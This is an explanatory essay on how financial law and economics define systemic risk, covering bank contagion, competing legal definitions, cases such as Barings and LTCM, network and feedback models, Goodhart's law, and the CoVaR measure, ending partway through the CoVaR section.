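# Defining systemic risk for regulation, in finance and in frontier AI

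## What is systemic risk, and how has financial law defined it?

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, with serious harm beyond the part that failed first. The term comes from finance, where the system consists of banks, markets and the networks that carry payments between them. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, legislators in the United States and the European Union created new regulatory bodies to address it, and in 2024 the EU's AI Act extended the term to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Economists had not agreed on what the term meant before legislators adopted it. The Atlanta Fed's *What Is Systemic Risk Anyway* (2009), a note from one of the US central bank's regional banks, traced the term to policy discussions rather than theory. A search of EconLit, an index of economics research, found no paper with the words in its title before 1994.

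### How the failure of one bank reaches others

Dwyer (2010), an economist at the Atlanta Fed, calls runs on banking systems the original systemic risk, the one that led the United States and other countries to create central banks. A bank takes deposits that customers may withdraw at any time and lends most of the money out for years. The legal scholar Schwarcz (2008) notes in *Systemic Risk* that a bank's cash reserve is often less than 5 percent of its deposits. That is enough on an ordinary day, but if many depositors withdraw at once, the cash runs out, and the bank can fail even if its loans are sound. Depositors who expect others to withdraw do best to withdraw first, so the fear of a run helps to cause one.

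The damage spreads because banks lend to one another. *Containing Systemic Risk* (Whelan, 2009), a briefing for the European Parliament, illustrates this with three identical banks. Each has assets of €200: €100 lent to customers, €30 lent to each of the other two banks, and €40 in securities. Each owes €130 to depositors and €30 to each of the other banks, which leaves €10 of its own capital to absorb losses. Suppose Bank A loses €40 on its customer loans. This wipes out its capital, and after paying its depositors in full it has only €30 left to repay the €60 it owes B and C. B and C each lose €15, which is more than their €10 of capital, so they fail too.

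This is contagion in its simplest form, and A had little reason to prevent it. Of the €40 lost, A's shareholders bear €10, while B, C and their creditors bear the other €30. A manager who acts for A's shareholders considers only the €10 when deciding how risky a loan to make. Economists call the other €30 a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Schwarcz likens the result to the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder adds one more animal to a shared pasture until nobody can graze there. He argues for regulation because no bank gains enough from its own restraint to make it worthwhile.

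One bank's failure rarely causes a chain of others. When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The government protected all its creditors, so none of those banks lost anything. Kaufman and Scott (2003) report in *What Is Systemic Risk* that congressional staff calculated what could have happened without that protection. If creditors had lost 10 cents on the dollar, no other bank would have become insolvent, and if they had lost 60 cents, more than ten times the actual loss from the failure, 27 would have.

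Such calculations hold all other prices fixed, but Whelan's second example lets them change. Bank A now loses only €5. That halves its capital, so its assets rise from 20 to 39 times its capital, probably more than the rules allow. To shrink, it quickly sells half of its securities, which had been worth €20, for €18. It must value the other half at the same low price, which leaves it with €1 of capital. B and C own the same kind of securities, so each loses €4, though neither has made a bad loan. Worried about A, they stop renewing their loans to it. A cannot repay, so B and C lose money on those loans as well. Each bank acted prudently, but their combined actions turned a €5 loss into a crisis. Risk that arises from participants' reactions in this way is called endogenous.

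B and C suffered partly because they held the same assets as A. Such a common exposure can cause banks to fail together even when they owe each other nothing. Kaufman and Scott describe how one bank's failure can suggest trouble in farmland, oil or property, which leads depositors to ask which other banks lent against the same thing. Finding out takes time, so for some days they withdraw their money from every bank that looks similar. Banks may even choose to hold similar assets. *Where the Risks Lie* (Benoit, Colliard and colleagues, 2015), a survey of 220 papers on systemic risk, describes models in which a rescue costs a government roughly the same however many banks it saves. The government then steps in only when many are failing, so a bank is safest when it takes the same risks as the others.

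Even for the Great Depression, scholars still dispute how many bank failures were caused by contagion and how many by losses that hit many banks at once. Around 2,000 American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933. Schwarcz cites an estimate that contagion and chains of illiquidity caused between a third and a half of the failures. Kaufman and Scott hold that few if any of the failed banks were solvent to begin with, and that the 28 percent of banks that failed in 1933 held only 12 percent of deposits. Part of the disagreement is over what "solvent" means, since a bank whose bonds have lost half their value in a panic is insolvent at current prices but may be healthy if prices recover within a year.

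### Systemic and systematic risk

Finance has a second term that differs by two letters. Systematic risk is the risk that the whole market moves, and an investor cannot escape it by spreading money over many investments, since they all fall together. Benoit and colleagues separate the two by asking what each institution would earn if it were alone in the world. For institution *i* a simple version is:

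π̂ᵢ = (ρˢ + εˢ) × yᵢˢ + (ρᵢ + εᵢ) × yᵢᴵ

Here yᵢˢ is the amount the institution has invested in assets that move with the market, and yᵢᴵ is the amount it has invested in ventures of its own. The two ρ terms are average returns, and the ε terms are random shocks with an average of zero. Systematic risk is the risk of a large negative εˢ, which hurts all institutions at once and could occur even if banks never dealt with one another.

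Systemic risk arises when an institution's actual payoff, πᵢ, differs from π̂ᵢ because other institutions exist. Contagion can then be identified exactly by the condition Cov(πᵢ, πⱼ | εˢ = 0) > 0, which means that two banks' payoffs tend to rise and fall together even when there is no shock to the market as a whole. With amplification, as in the fire sale in Whelan's second example, a given market shock does more damage to each bank when the banks' combined exposure to the market is larger.

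Schwarcz warns regulators against suppressing ordinary downturns in the name of preventing systemic risk, because he credits downturns with curbing inflation and excessive interest rates. Zigrand (2014), in *Systems and Systemic Risk in Finance and Economics*, starts by defining a system. A collection of banks becomes a banking system when the banks are connected and together perform a function that no single bank performs. Only something with a function can break down. Following the economist Frank Knight, Zigrand notes that people agree on what it means for a watch to work, but agree much less on what it means for an economy to work. Anyone who drafts a definition of systemic risk has to take a position on what a working economy is, or leave that to whoever applies the law.

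### What a legal definition is for

Benoit and colleagues begin with a common view of systemic risk as a "hard-to-define-but-you-know-it-when-you-see-it" concept. That is enough for historians studying past crises, but law must often apply the term before a crisis is visible.

A definition of systemic risk helps regulators decide whom to regulate and how strictly. This was the main purpose of *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) wrote at the request of the G20 governments. For this purpose, the criteria must be things regulators can observe in normal times, years before any failure.

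Systemic risk can also be grounds for using emergency powers. A 1991 US statute requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, to deal with a failed bank at the lowest cost and let uninsured creditors take losses. Congress made an exception for systemic risk. According to Kaufman and Scott, using it requires written agreement from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and from the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. The banking industry then pays for the loss. The decision may have to be made over a weekend, and the safeguard lies more in how many officials must approve it than in how systemic risk is defined.

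The definition also matters in court, because a company that objects to stricter rules can ask a judge whether the authority found what the statute requires. The judge needs elements to check, such as a chain of losses or harm to the wider economy. If the statute offers only a phrase, the judge must either defer to the authority or supply a meaning. Regulators have good reason to want a definition broad enough to cover the next crisis, which may not resemble the last, but firms also have good reason to want one precise enough to hold the regulator to.

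Wherever the law draws the line, regulators will make two kinds of error. They will regulate some firms whose failure would have hurt nobody else, and they will miss some whose failure brings others down and causes a crisis. The first error imposes needless costs on the firm and possibly its customers. Anabtawi and Schwarcz (2013), in *Regulating Ex Post*, warn that tight rules discourage worthwhile risks and push business beyond their reach. In an emergency, the same error is an unnecessary rescue, which costs taxpayers money and leads other firms to expect one.

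Reducing one error usually increases the other. Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken built an early-warning indicator at the European Central Bank to signal costly booms and busts. Whelan reports that it gave no warning in 40 percent of the quarters that preceded one, and a false alarm in 20 percent of the quarters that did not. If one quarter in ten precedes a bust, the indicator would give 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones in a hundred quarters, so three in four alarms would be wrong.

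The errors also differ in how easy they are to detect afterwards. A missed danger is widely reported, but an unnecessary regulation goes undetected because nobody sees the harmless failure that would have followed without it. Dwyer points out that, conversely, a regulator who does prevent a crisis will be told there was never going to be one.

### Five wordings

Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk most broadly, as the probability that an entire system breaks down, rather than just its individual parts. The evidence is that most or all of the parts move together, as when banks fail in clusters or many securities prices fall at once. They also list three narrower meanings from the literature: a large shock to the whole economy, without specifying how the damage spreads; a chain reaction, in which one bank's default causes the next to fail; and a common shock that sets off a wave of reassessment.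 Dwyer thought their broad definition was probably the best published so far, but found "breakdown" too vague to use. He proposed the risk of a breakdown in people's ability to transact by their customary procedures, which is at least something one could observe.

Schwarcz defines systemic risk as the risk that a shock, such as the failure of a market or institution, will set off either a chain of failures among markets or institutions or a chain of significant losses at financial institutions. The chain must also make capital more expensive or harder to get. He arrived at this definition after finding that earlier ones shared almost nothing except a trigger followed by a chain of bad consequences. It sets no minimum size, so a strict reading would include even a small rise in borrowing costs if a chain of significant losses caused it.

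The IMF, BIS and FSB instead define systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and employment outside finance. Disruption includes services becoming temporarily unavailable or sharply more expensive. The definition does not require contagion between banks. Impairment of one part of the system is enough if the resulting harm could spread to the rest of the economy. Whelan objected within weeks that this describes what goes wrong in a crisis but not what makes a system unstable. He preferred to define systemic risk as the risk of breakdown "due to linkages between institutions".

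EU law adopted most of the 2009 wording. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to watch over the financial system as a whole. Article 2(c), as amended, defines systemic risk as a "risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy of the Union or of one or more member states, and the working of the internal market. The original text did not specify whose real economy it meant. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2176 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) made it clear that damage to a single member state's economy can count. Read literally, the definition still requires harm to the internal market as well, because it joins the two with "and".

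The ESRB's definition omits the G20 report's requirement that an impairment of the financial system cause the disruption. That requirement appears elsewhere in EU law, alongside the ESRB's definition. The European Union's *Article 22 General provisions on systemic risk* (2020), from one of the regulations on the EU's financial supervisory authorities, directs the authority to consider systemic risk as the ESRB regulation defines it. The next sentence of the article directs it to address disruptions that an impairment has caused.

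The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allows the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of regulators, to place a non-bank financial company under stricter supervision if the company could pose a "threat to the financial stability of the United States". The Act lists factors for the council to weigh but does not define "threat" or "financial stability". The phrase leaves open how probable the company's distress must be, how much damage would amount to instability, and whether the damage must spread beyond the financial sector.

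| Definition | What the system is | What counts as breakdown | Must the harm spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott | Banking, and other financial sectors such as securities markets | Unspecified; the evidence is that most parts fall together | Not in the general definition; yes for chain reactions and common shocks |
| Schwarcz | Financial institutions and markets together | Capital becomes dearer or scarcer | Yes, along a chain of failures or significant losses |
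| IMF, BIS and FSB | Institutions, markets, instruments and infrastructure | Financial services stop or become much more expensive | Not within finance; it must be able to reach the real economy |
| ESRB Regulation, Article 2(c) | All financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures | "Disruption", without further definition | Not within finance; it must be able to reach the real economy and the internal market |
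| Dodd-Frank Act | The US financial system, by implication | Undefined | Unstated |

The level of detail in these definitions does not match the powers of the bodies that use them. The EU's definition says that every type of intermediary, market and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree, so it excludes nobody. That does little harm because the ESRB, which uses this definition, works mainly through warnings and recommendations. FSOC can impose burdens on a named company, yet its definition is the least detailed of the five.

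### Three cases

Three events that predate the definitions show where their wordings differ. In February 1995 the London merchant bank Barings collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost over £800 million on derivatives, more than the bank's capital. The Bank of England declined to rescue it with public money, and the Dutch group ING bought it for £1. No other bank failed as a result. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came close to default after Russia stopped paying its debts and bond prices moved against the fund, and the Federal Reserve arranged a settlement with its creditors. From March 2000 to October 2002 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value, but the banking system remained largely intact.

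The definitions agree that the failure of Barings was not systemic. The rest of the system carried on, so there was neither the breakdown of a system that Kaufman and Scott require nor the chain of failures that Schwarcz requires. Customers could move to other banks, so there was no significant disruption of services, which the international bodies require. Dwyer dismisses as "fanciful" the idea that a failure is systemic when no other institution fails as a result. His test is easy to apply once the effects of a failure are known, but it is not much help beforehand, when a central bank has to decide whether to intervene.

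Whether Barings' default would ruin its creditors could be calculated on the Saturday by listing what each was owed and comparing it with their capital, as congressional staff did for Continental Illinois. It was harder to know whether depositors elsewhere would panic, because that depended on the mood at the time. The IMF, BIS and FSB observe that when the economy is weak, even the failure of a fairly unimportant institution can trigger a general loss of confidence. The same loss at the same bank might therefore have deserved a different verdict in the autumn of 2008.

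LTCM is a harder case because the feared harm did not happen. Schwarcz treats it as a leading example of systemic risk that arises in markets, relying on congressional testimony by William McDonough, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. McDonough thought that if LTCM had suddenly defaulted, its trading partners would have rushed to close out hundreds of billions of dollars in positions at once. Prices would have moved sharply, and some credit and interest-rate markets might have stopped working for a day or longer. On this account, LTCM meets Schwarcz's definition, Dwyer's, and those of the G20 report and the ESRB, where potential harm is enough. It could also have met FSOC's test, had the council existed. Whether it meets Kaufman and Scott's definition is unclear. They also refer to a probability, but the evidence they ask for is parts of the system falling together, and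 the settlement kept any chain of failures from starting.

The effects of Barings' failure are known, but nobody can know what LTCM's failure would have done, and the main witness to the danger came from the institution that had stepped in. The best available check is to compare LTCM with Amaranth, another hedge fund, which failed in 2006. Schwarcz argues that LTCM mattered because of the size of its exposures, not because it was a hedge fund. He cites a later analysis of Amaranth, whose failure posed little risk to the system because its losses fell in a small and isolated market. The comparison makes his reading plausible, and it means that a legal category such as "hedge fund" would have covered both funds despite the difference in the risk they posed.

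The definitions differ most clearly on the technology crash. Kaufman and Scott count simultaneous falls in the prices of many securities as evidence of systemic risk in securities markets. By that standard, the crash qualifies from its first bad month, whatever its outcome. But every long fall in share prices also qualifies, so the standard doesn't separate systemic from systematic risk. Schwarcz would class the crash as systematic. Capital did become scarce for young technology firms, which meets half of his definition, but a chain of failing institutions didn't cause the scarcity. He quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, on the difficulty of telling the two apart, since one observer may see a market failure where another sees a harsh but healthy outcome.

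The IMF, BIS and FSB address this kind of case in a footnote. Under it, a collapse in the price of an asset is not a systemic event unless it disrupts some financial service, even if it makes people poorer and slows the economy. If the same collapse weakens banks so much that they lend less, it is systemic. The definition therefore excludes the technology crash but includes the fall in American house prices a few years later. The ESRB regulation has neither the footnote nor the causal clause, and its definition of the financial system expressly includes markets and products. A lawyer could argue that a fall of three-quarters on a major stock exchange is itself a disruption in the financial system, with serious consequences for the real economy. FSOC's power to designate companies has little relevance here, because when share prices fall there is no company to designate.

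In the spring of 2000 nobody could have applied the footnote with confidence. Its answer depends on who held the shares, how much of the money they had borrowed and from whom, and how quickly the lenders could demand it back. These facts already existed, and a regulator could in principle have collected them, but the data were still missing in 2009. Whelan lists the gaps that year, including banks' derivatives positions, hedge funds' dealings with the rest of the system, and cross-border exposures. His own definition, breakdown through linkages, would classify all three cases sensibly for someone who could see the linkages. Without the data, it also can't be applied until after a crash.

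Taylor (2010), in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, asked whether the term could be used to classify firms in advance as systemically important. He found it still as vague as when Kaufman and Scott wrote about it.

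## Why are the factors of systemic risk hard to specify in advance?

A law that lists the sources of systemic risk, such as size, heavy borrowing or links to other firms, may not make up for the lack of an agreed definition. Such a list could work if those features reliably made a failure more damaging, but there are four reasons for doubt. A feature that protects the system from one shock may expose it to another. Participants create much of the risk themselves by reacting to one another, often while markets look calm. A firm's importance changes with the state of the economy. And once regulators publish a criterion, firms change the behaviour it measures.

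### The same links can absorb or spread losses

Economists disagreed for years about whether debts between banks make the banking system safer. Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale argued in 2000 that a bank with many creditors divides its losses among them, so each can bear its share. Others modelled distress as an epidemic, which can spread through each additional link between banks. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) presents a model in which either side can be right, depending on the size of the loss.

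For example, suppose a bank fails and still can't repay 24 of what it owes after using up its own capital. If it owes the money equally to three banks, each with capital of 10, each loses 8 and survives. If it owes everything to one such bank, that bank loses 24 and fails. But if the loss is 36, each of the three banks loses 12 and fails, whereas a single lender would have failed alone. Spreading the loss therefore prevents one failure when the loss is 24 but causes two more when it is 36. The effect reverses at 30, the combined capital of the three banks.

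The single lender fails alone only if the creditors who bear losses beyond its capital are depositors or others outside the banking system. If it has borrowed heavily from a second bank, and the second from a third, those losses can pass to the second bank and then to the third. A loss of 24 then uses up the capital of the first two banks and 4 of the third's. A loss of 36 bankrupts all three.

| Who bears the loss | Banks that fail after a loss of 24 | Banks that fail after a loss of 36 |
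|---|---|---|
| Three banks, equally | 0 | 3 |
| Three banks in a chain | 2 | 3 |
| One bank, then its depositors | 1 | 1 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version for *n* banks that all lend and borrow the same total amount. In a normal period each bank earns *a* and must first pay *v* to depositors and other senior creditors, which leaves it *a* − *v* to spare. One bank then earns less than usual by an amount ε. The result turns on a critical value:

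ε* = n(a − v)

The threshold ε* is the spare cash of the whole system. Suppose that debts between banks are large enough for contagion to occur. When a shock ε is smaller than ε*, the safest system is the one in which every bank borrows equally from every other, and the most fragile is a ring in which each bank borrows from one neighbour. When ε is larger than ε*, the fully connected system becomes as fragile as the ring, and both are more fragile than a system made up of groups of banks with very little debt between the groups.

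The reason is that losses can be absorbed by healthy banks' spare cash or borne by the failed bank's depositors and other senior creditors. A dense network draws on all of the spare cash, while a weakly connected one leaves more of the loss with the senior creditors. The result confirmed a conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, who in 2009 described dense financial networks as "robust-yet-fragile".

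This matters for existing rules such as the Dodd-Frank Act, which limits how much a firm may have at stake with any single counterparty, to stop one firm's distress from spreading. In the example, such a limit replaces the single lender with three. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that limits designed for small shocks may be counterproductive if the shocks turn out to be large. A bank's size is also an ambiguous indicator of systemic risk, because large banks with plenty of capital and simple business models can steady the system in times of stress, according to the IMF, BIS and FSB.

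Even a regulator who knew that a large shock was coming would find it hard to say which bank was the most dangerously connected. Common measures of a bank's centrality in a network suit systems in which effects are proportional to causes. Debt does not work like that, because a lender loses nothing until the borrower defaults. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different measure, the harmonic distance from bank *i* to a failed bank *j*:

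mᵢⱼ = 1 + Σₖ≠ⱼ (yᵢₖ / y) × mₖⱼ

Here yᵢₖ is what bank *k* owes bank *i*, and *y* is the total that each bank has lent to others. A bank is close to the failed bank if it has lent heavily to banks that are close to the failed bank. After a large enough shock, every bank within a certain distance fails. To calculate these distances, a regulator would need to know what every bank owes every other bank.

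However, the ambiguity concerns the pattern of debts, not their amount. In the same model, multiplying all debts between banks by the same factor makes the system more fragile whatever their pattern, because each bank has more to lose when another fails. More spare cash raises the critical value. A regulator can therefore restrain borrowing between banks and require more capital without guessing the size of the next shock. The model is also narrow, since it takes the pattern of lending as given and leaves out fire sales and the withdrawal of short-term loans. It proves that the effect of connections can reverse, but it does not estimate how often this happens in real banking systems.

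### Risk that builds in calm markets

Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, start from the premises that traders react to what happens around them and that their reactions change what happens. When both are true, past prices are a poor guide to future danger. A roulette player can estimate the odds from earlier spins because bets don't affect the wheel, but a poker player can't do the same because the result depends on what the other players do.

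Their main illustration is the Millennium Bridge, an £18 million footbridge over the Thames. It began to sway violently moments after it opened in June 2000, then closed for more than 18 months. Each pedestrian pushes slightly sideways with every step. Among thousands of people walking independently, these pushes should cancel out, and the chance of everyone falling into step seems close to zero. But when the bridge moved, people shifted their weight together to keep their balance, which moved the bridge further. Engineers later found that the movement increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then increased sharply with ten more.

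Reactions in markets usually cancel out as well. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics gives the example of news that leads some investors to buy an asset and others to sell it. Trouble comes when they all do the same thing, as in the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds were using portfolio insurance, a technique that imitated a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Long-term put options were not available, so the funds sold shares as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose.

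The amount to sell depended on the option's delta:

Δ = dΠ / dp

Delta is the change in the option's price, Π, for a small change in the share price, *p*. For a put option, delta is negative and becomes more negative as the share price falls. If delta goes from −0.3 to −0.5, a fund holding 70 of every 100 shares must cut this to 50. One small fund can do so without affecting the market. By 1987, about $100 billion was invested in this way, some 3 percent of the value of the market. Danielsson and Shin report that shares fell by about 10 percent from 14 to 16 October. Under the formulas, the funds should have sold about $12 billion, but they had sold only about $4 billion. They still had the rest to sell when the market opened on Monday 19 October, the day of the crash.

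Calm markets can make this kind of risk worse. The hedge fund LTCM was so successful before its near-collapse in 1998 that other funds and the trading desks of investment banks copied its bets. Danielsson and Shin argue that calm markets gave all of them a false sense of security and encouraged them to borrow more. When prices moved against these bets, lenders demanded more collateral, which set off a fire sale.

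Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014), in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*, describe a similar effect, which they call the "volatility paradox". In their model, risk that participants create persists in a crisis even when risk from outside is very low. An earlier version (Brunnermeier and Sannikov, 2012) traces this to borrowing. When outside risk is low, the model's expert investors take on more debt, which makes the system more prone to sudden bursts of volatility. Financial products that share risk more efficiently may also lead to more debt and more frequent crises.

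Recent volatility may be a poor measure of systemic risk because it depends on how market participants are currently behaving. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) defines risk in equilibrium as a fixed point, where participants act on the risk they perceive and their actions produce that same level of risk. The risk that a regulator measures in a quiet year is therefore produced by that year's behaviour. A rule that let banks borrow more whenever volatility fell would encourage a change in behaviour that makes the next shock worse.

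Regulators can still measure some factors. Danielsson and Shin see no harm in the roulette view when traders hold diverse opinions and positions, but they expect trouble when most traders share a view of where prices are heading and have made similar bets. A regulator could look for such crowding and for the debt behind it. Brunnermeier and Sannikov's argument discredits one indicator but supports using leverage, the size of a firm's assets relative to its own capital. They conclude that leverage determines how far the economy is from a crisis.

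It is less clear that anyone could turn that indicator into a threshold. Engineers found the bridge's critical number of people by running tests after it had failed, and nobody can test a market that way. The historical evidence is also selective. Danielsson and Shin discuss three episodes in which feedback did great damage, including two days in October 1998 when the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen. They don't count the times when traders crowded into similar positions and nothing happened.

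### Dependence on the state of the economy

In the earlier example, three banks shared a loss of 24 and all survived. Suppose that a recession has already reduced each bank's capital from 10 to 7. The same loss of 8 each now makes all three fail, although the failed bank and its debts are the same as before. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, when a shock hits *p* banks at once, the critical value for each similarly falls to n(a − v)/p. In a system of ten banks, each with 5 to spare, a single bank's loss becomes critical at 50. If two banks suffer losses together, 25 each is enough.

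A bank's importance therefore depends partly on other banks, and also on public institutions. The IMF, BIS and FSB observe that a bank's failure does less harm where the authorities can close it in an orderly way and where the systems for settling trades are robust. They also conclude that drawing a sharp line between systemic and other firms risks overlooking threats, because more firms matter in turbulent times.

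In 2009 the IMF, BIS and FSB surveyed 27 central banks and received 30 responses, some of them from supervisory agencies. The survey asked respondents to rank the factors that made institutions, markets and instruments systemic, for the periods before and after the financial crisis began. Six countries preferred not to, citing the difficulty of assessing importance in advance. Among those that did, only one ranked leverage first for banks before the crisis, and the general view was that size mattered most. For the period after the crisis began, size was still the most common choice, but more respondents chose links to other firms, leverage or maturity mismatch, which means paying for long-term assets with short-term debt. The true change in opinion may have been larger, because respondents gave both rankings in mid-2009, when they already knew which banks had failed and why.

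Regulators could respond by reassessing firms regularly and more often under stress, as the 2009 report suggests. The report also sketches a scorecard that grades firms from A to E instead of giving a yes or no. But frequent updating causes a problem if requirements follow the assessments. The IMF (2010) warned that capital charges based on measured systemic risk would tend to rise in downturns and fall in booms. Banks would then need more capital just when they were losing it, and some would meet the requirement by selling assets or lending less.

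British regulators had faced a similar problem with life insurers, which had to show that they could remain solvent if share prices fell by a further 25 percent. According to Danielsson and Shin, the authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They weakened it again when share prices fell in 2002, because it would have made the downturn more dangerous by forcing insurers that were close to failing to sell shares into a falling market.

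The alternative is to assess what every firm's failure would do in the middle of a crisis. This avoids the cycle of tightening and loosening, but the result then depends on how severe a crisis the regulator assumes, and in a severe enough one almost any bank would count as systemically important. The dependence on conditions does little to weaken the case for regulating the largest and most connected banks, some of which the IMF, BIS and FSB expect to matter in all conditions. It does make the classification of firms of middling size and connectedness uncertain, and those firms are the most likely to dispute it.

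### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it. Zigrand connects this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in past data reflect how people behaved under the old rules. If a government changes the rules to exploit a pattern, people's behaviour changes and the pattern may disappear.

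The argument applies to systemic risk because the criterion is a proxy that tends to accompany the danger but isn't the danger itself, and firms gain by changing their score on it. Many will do this when it is cheaper than reducing the risk. Suppose that stricter rules apply to any bank with more than €100 billion of assets on 31 December. A bank with €102 billion can sell €3 billion of bonds on 30 December and buy them back in January. Or it can move some of its lending to a separate fund that it has quietly promised to support. Either way, it falls below the threshold but remains as dangerous as before.

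The IMF, BIS and FSB proposed general principles instead of detailed numerical criteria, partly because firms can adapt to such criteria. They pointed out that firms will arrange their business to avoid meeting a criterion that leads to stricter rules, but may try to meet one that leads to public support in a crisis. They also feared that a rigorous published method would give regulators false confidence.

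Moving business elsewhere defeats the rule and also removes evidence of the risk. Indicators usually rely on data that regulated firms already report, so they typically don't cover firms outside the regulators' reach. If a bank moves risky lending to such a firm, the part of the system that regulators measure looks safer. A limit on size could cause a similar problem if ten small banks with the same investments replaced one large bank. The IMF, BIS and FSB note that a cluster of small institutions can matter as much as a large one if they get into trouble together.

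Some responses to a rule are what the regulator intended, however, as when banks borrow less because a rule limits borrowing. How much Goodhart's law matters depends on how closely the proxy is tied to the harm and how hard it is to fake. It costs a bank much less to hold fewer assets for one day a year than to keep twice as much capital all year. Regulators can use averages instead of year-end figures. They can also judge firms by what they do rather than by their legal form, as the G20 asked.

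Regulators can also keep some discretion so that firms can't calculate exactly how to avoid regulation, but then the rules are less precise than firms and courts want. How much firms game the criteria is an empirical question, and researchers have found signs that large banks manage the scores regulators use to rank them.

### Vulnerabilities and triggers

Defenders of a list have one reply to all four arguments. A financial crisis needs a trigger, the event that sets it off, and a vulnerability, a lasting weakness that lets the damage spread. Zigrand thinks researchers are unlikely to forecast the next trigger, but he argues that they can study how fragile the system is and redesign it so that shocks spread less. A regulator doesn't have to predict which bank will fail, or when, to see that many banks could not survive a modest loss.

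The events of 1998 illustrate the distinction. Even with hindsight, Danielsson and Shin find it hard to say exactly when the market turned against LTCM and its imitators, though they suggest that the closure of a bond-trading desk at the investment bank Salomon Brothers on 6 July was a milestone. But they think the collapse was only a matter of time, because so many traders had made the same bets with borrowed money that a small shock would have been enough to cause it. It was easier to be confident of this four years later, when they wrote, but the borrowing and the imitation did exist before the trigger.

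Some vulnerabilities appear in crisis after crisis, including leverage, short-term funding and fast credit growth. A bank whose assets are 10 times its capital loses all of that capital if the assets fall 10 percent in value, and at 20 times, a 5 percent fall is enough. The IMF, BIS and FSB add that leverage spreads distress, because investors who have borrowed must sell after a smaller fall in prices. Short-term funding exposes a bank to runs, and historical studies have found that fast credit growth often precedes banking crises.

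Research on systemic risk supports the idea that its factors can be listed in advance. Benoit and colleagues sort the theories in their survey into ten sources of systemic risk and match each source with one or more regulatory tools. For example, regulators can require banks to hold assets that sell quickly, in case they run short of cash, and to build up extra capital in good times, to protect against cycles of borrowing. They can also extend deposit insurance to prevent runs. The theories come from 35 years of research, and many describe mechanisms that were familiar well before 2007.

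Of the four arguments, this reply most weakens the one from endogenous risk. High leverage and crowded positions are vulnerabilities, and Danielsson and Shin recommend looking for the conditions that make feedback likely. But the mechanism still takes a new form each time. Portfolio insurance forced investors to sell in 1987, and lenders' demands for collateral forced them to sell in 1998. A rule against selling by formula might have helped in the first crisis but would have missed much of the second. A rule against anything that could force many investors to sell at once would cover both, but it would be almost as hard to apply as a rule against systemic risk.

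State dependence is also less of an obstacle. The state of the economy includes how much capital banks have and how soon their lenders can withdraw, so a regulator who tracks these vulnerabilities is already tracking part of the state. This helps with rules that apply to all banks, but less with a list of named firms, because a firm's place on the list can change between reviews even if its own business does not.

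Regulators can more or less identify leverage as a vulnerability without knowing what will trigger a crisis. But dense links between banks are a vulnerability only if the shock is large, so regulators cannot classify them without predicting something about the trigger. Benoit and colleagues list limits on large exposures among the remedies for contagion, but the model of Acemoglu and colleagues implies that these limits can make a severe crisis worse.

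Goodhart's law is the strongest reason, because a list of vulnerabilities is itself a set of published criteria. If regulators restrict short-term borrowing by banks, some of it will move to firms that they don't supervise. The link between credit growth and crises may also weaken once regulators use it to set banks' capital requirements. The IMF, BIS and FSB report a disagreement about whether to use vulnerabilities when deciding which institutions are systemically important. One view is that doing so could signal that the government would rescue those institutions. The other is that the government would probably rescue them anyway, so it should supervise them closely beforehand.

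A list of vulnerabilities identifies which quantities to watch, but regulators must also decide how much leverage, short-term debt or credit growth is too much. Some leverage and short-term debt are normal, because every bank borrows and much of banking consists of using short-term deposits to make long-term loans.

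## Do statistical measures warn before a crisis?

A 2012 survey counted more than 30 statistical measures of systemic risk, many of them new since the financial crisis. Two of the best known, CoVaR and SRISK, use share prices to estimate how much a single firm contributes to the risk. Share prices are public and change daily, whereas much of the data on who owes what to whom is confidential. Shareholders also lose money when a bank fails, so they have a reason to look for any kind of trouble.

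A regulator might use a statistical measure of systemic risk to rank firms by the danger they pose, to warn that a crisis has become more likely, or to predict when it will begin. A measure that does one of these well may do the others badly. Similarly, a doctor can know which patients are most vulnerable to influenza without knowing whether or when an epidemic will come.

### CoVaR

Banks commonly measure their own risk by value at risk (VaR), the loss that they should exceed only rarely. If a bank's weekly VaR at the 99 percent level is 15 percent, its shares should lose more than 15 percent of their value in only one week in a hundred. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, apply the idea to the whole financial system. CoVaR is the system's VaR when a particular firm is in a particular condition. Their main measure, ΔCoVaR, is the increase in the system's VaR when firm *i* goes from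 an ordinary week to a very bad one:

ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(system | Xᵢ = VaRᵢ,₉₉) − CoVaR(system | Xᵢ = VaRᵢ,₅₀)

Here Xᵢ is the firm's loss as a percentage of its market value, VaRᵢ,₉₉ is its VaR at the 99 percent level, and VaRᵢ,₅₀ is its median loss.

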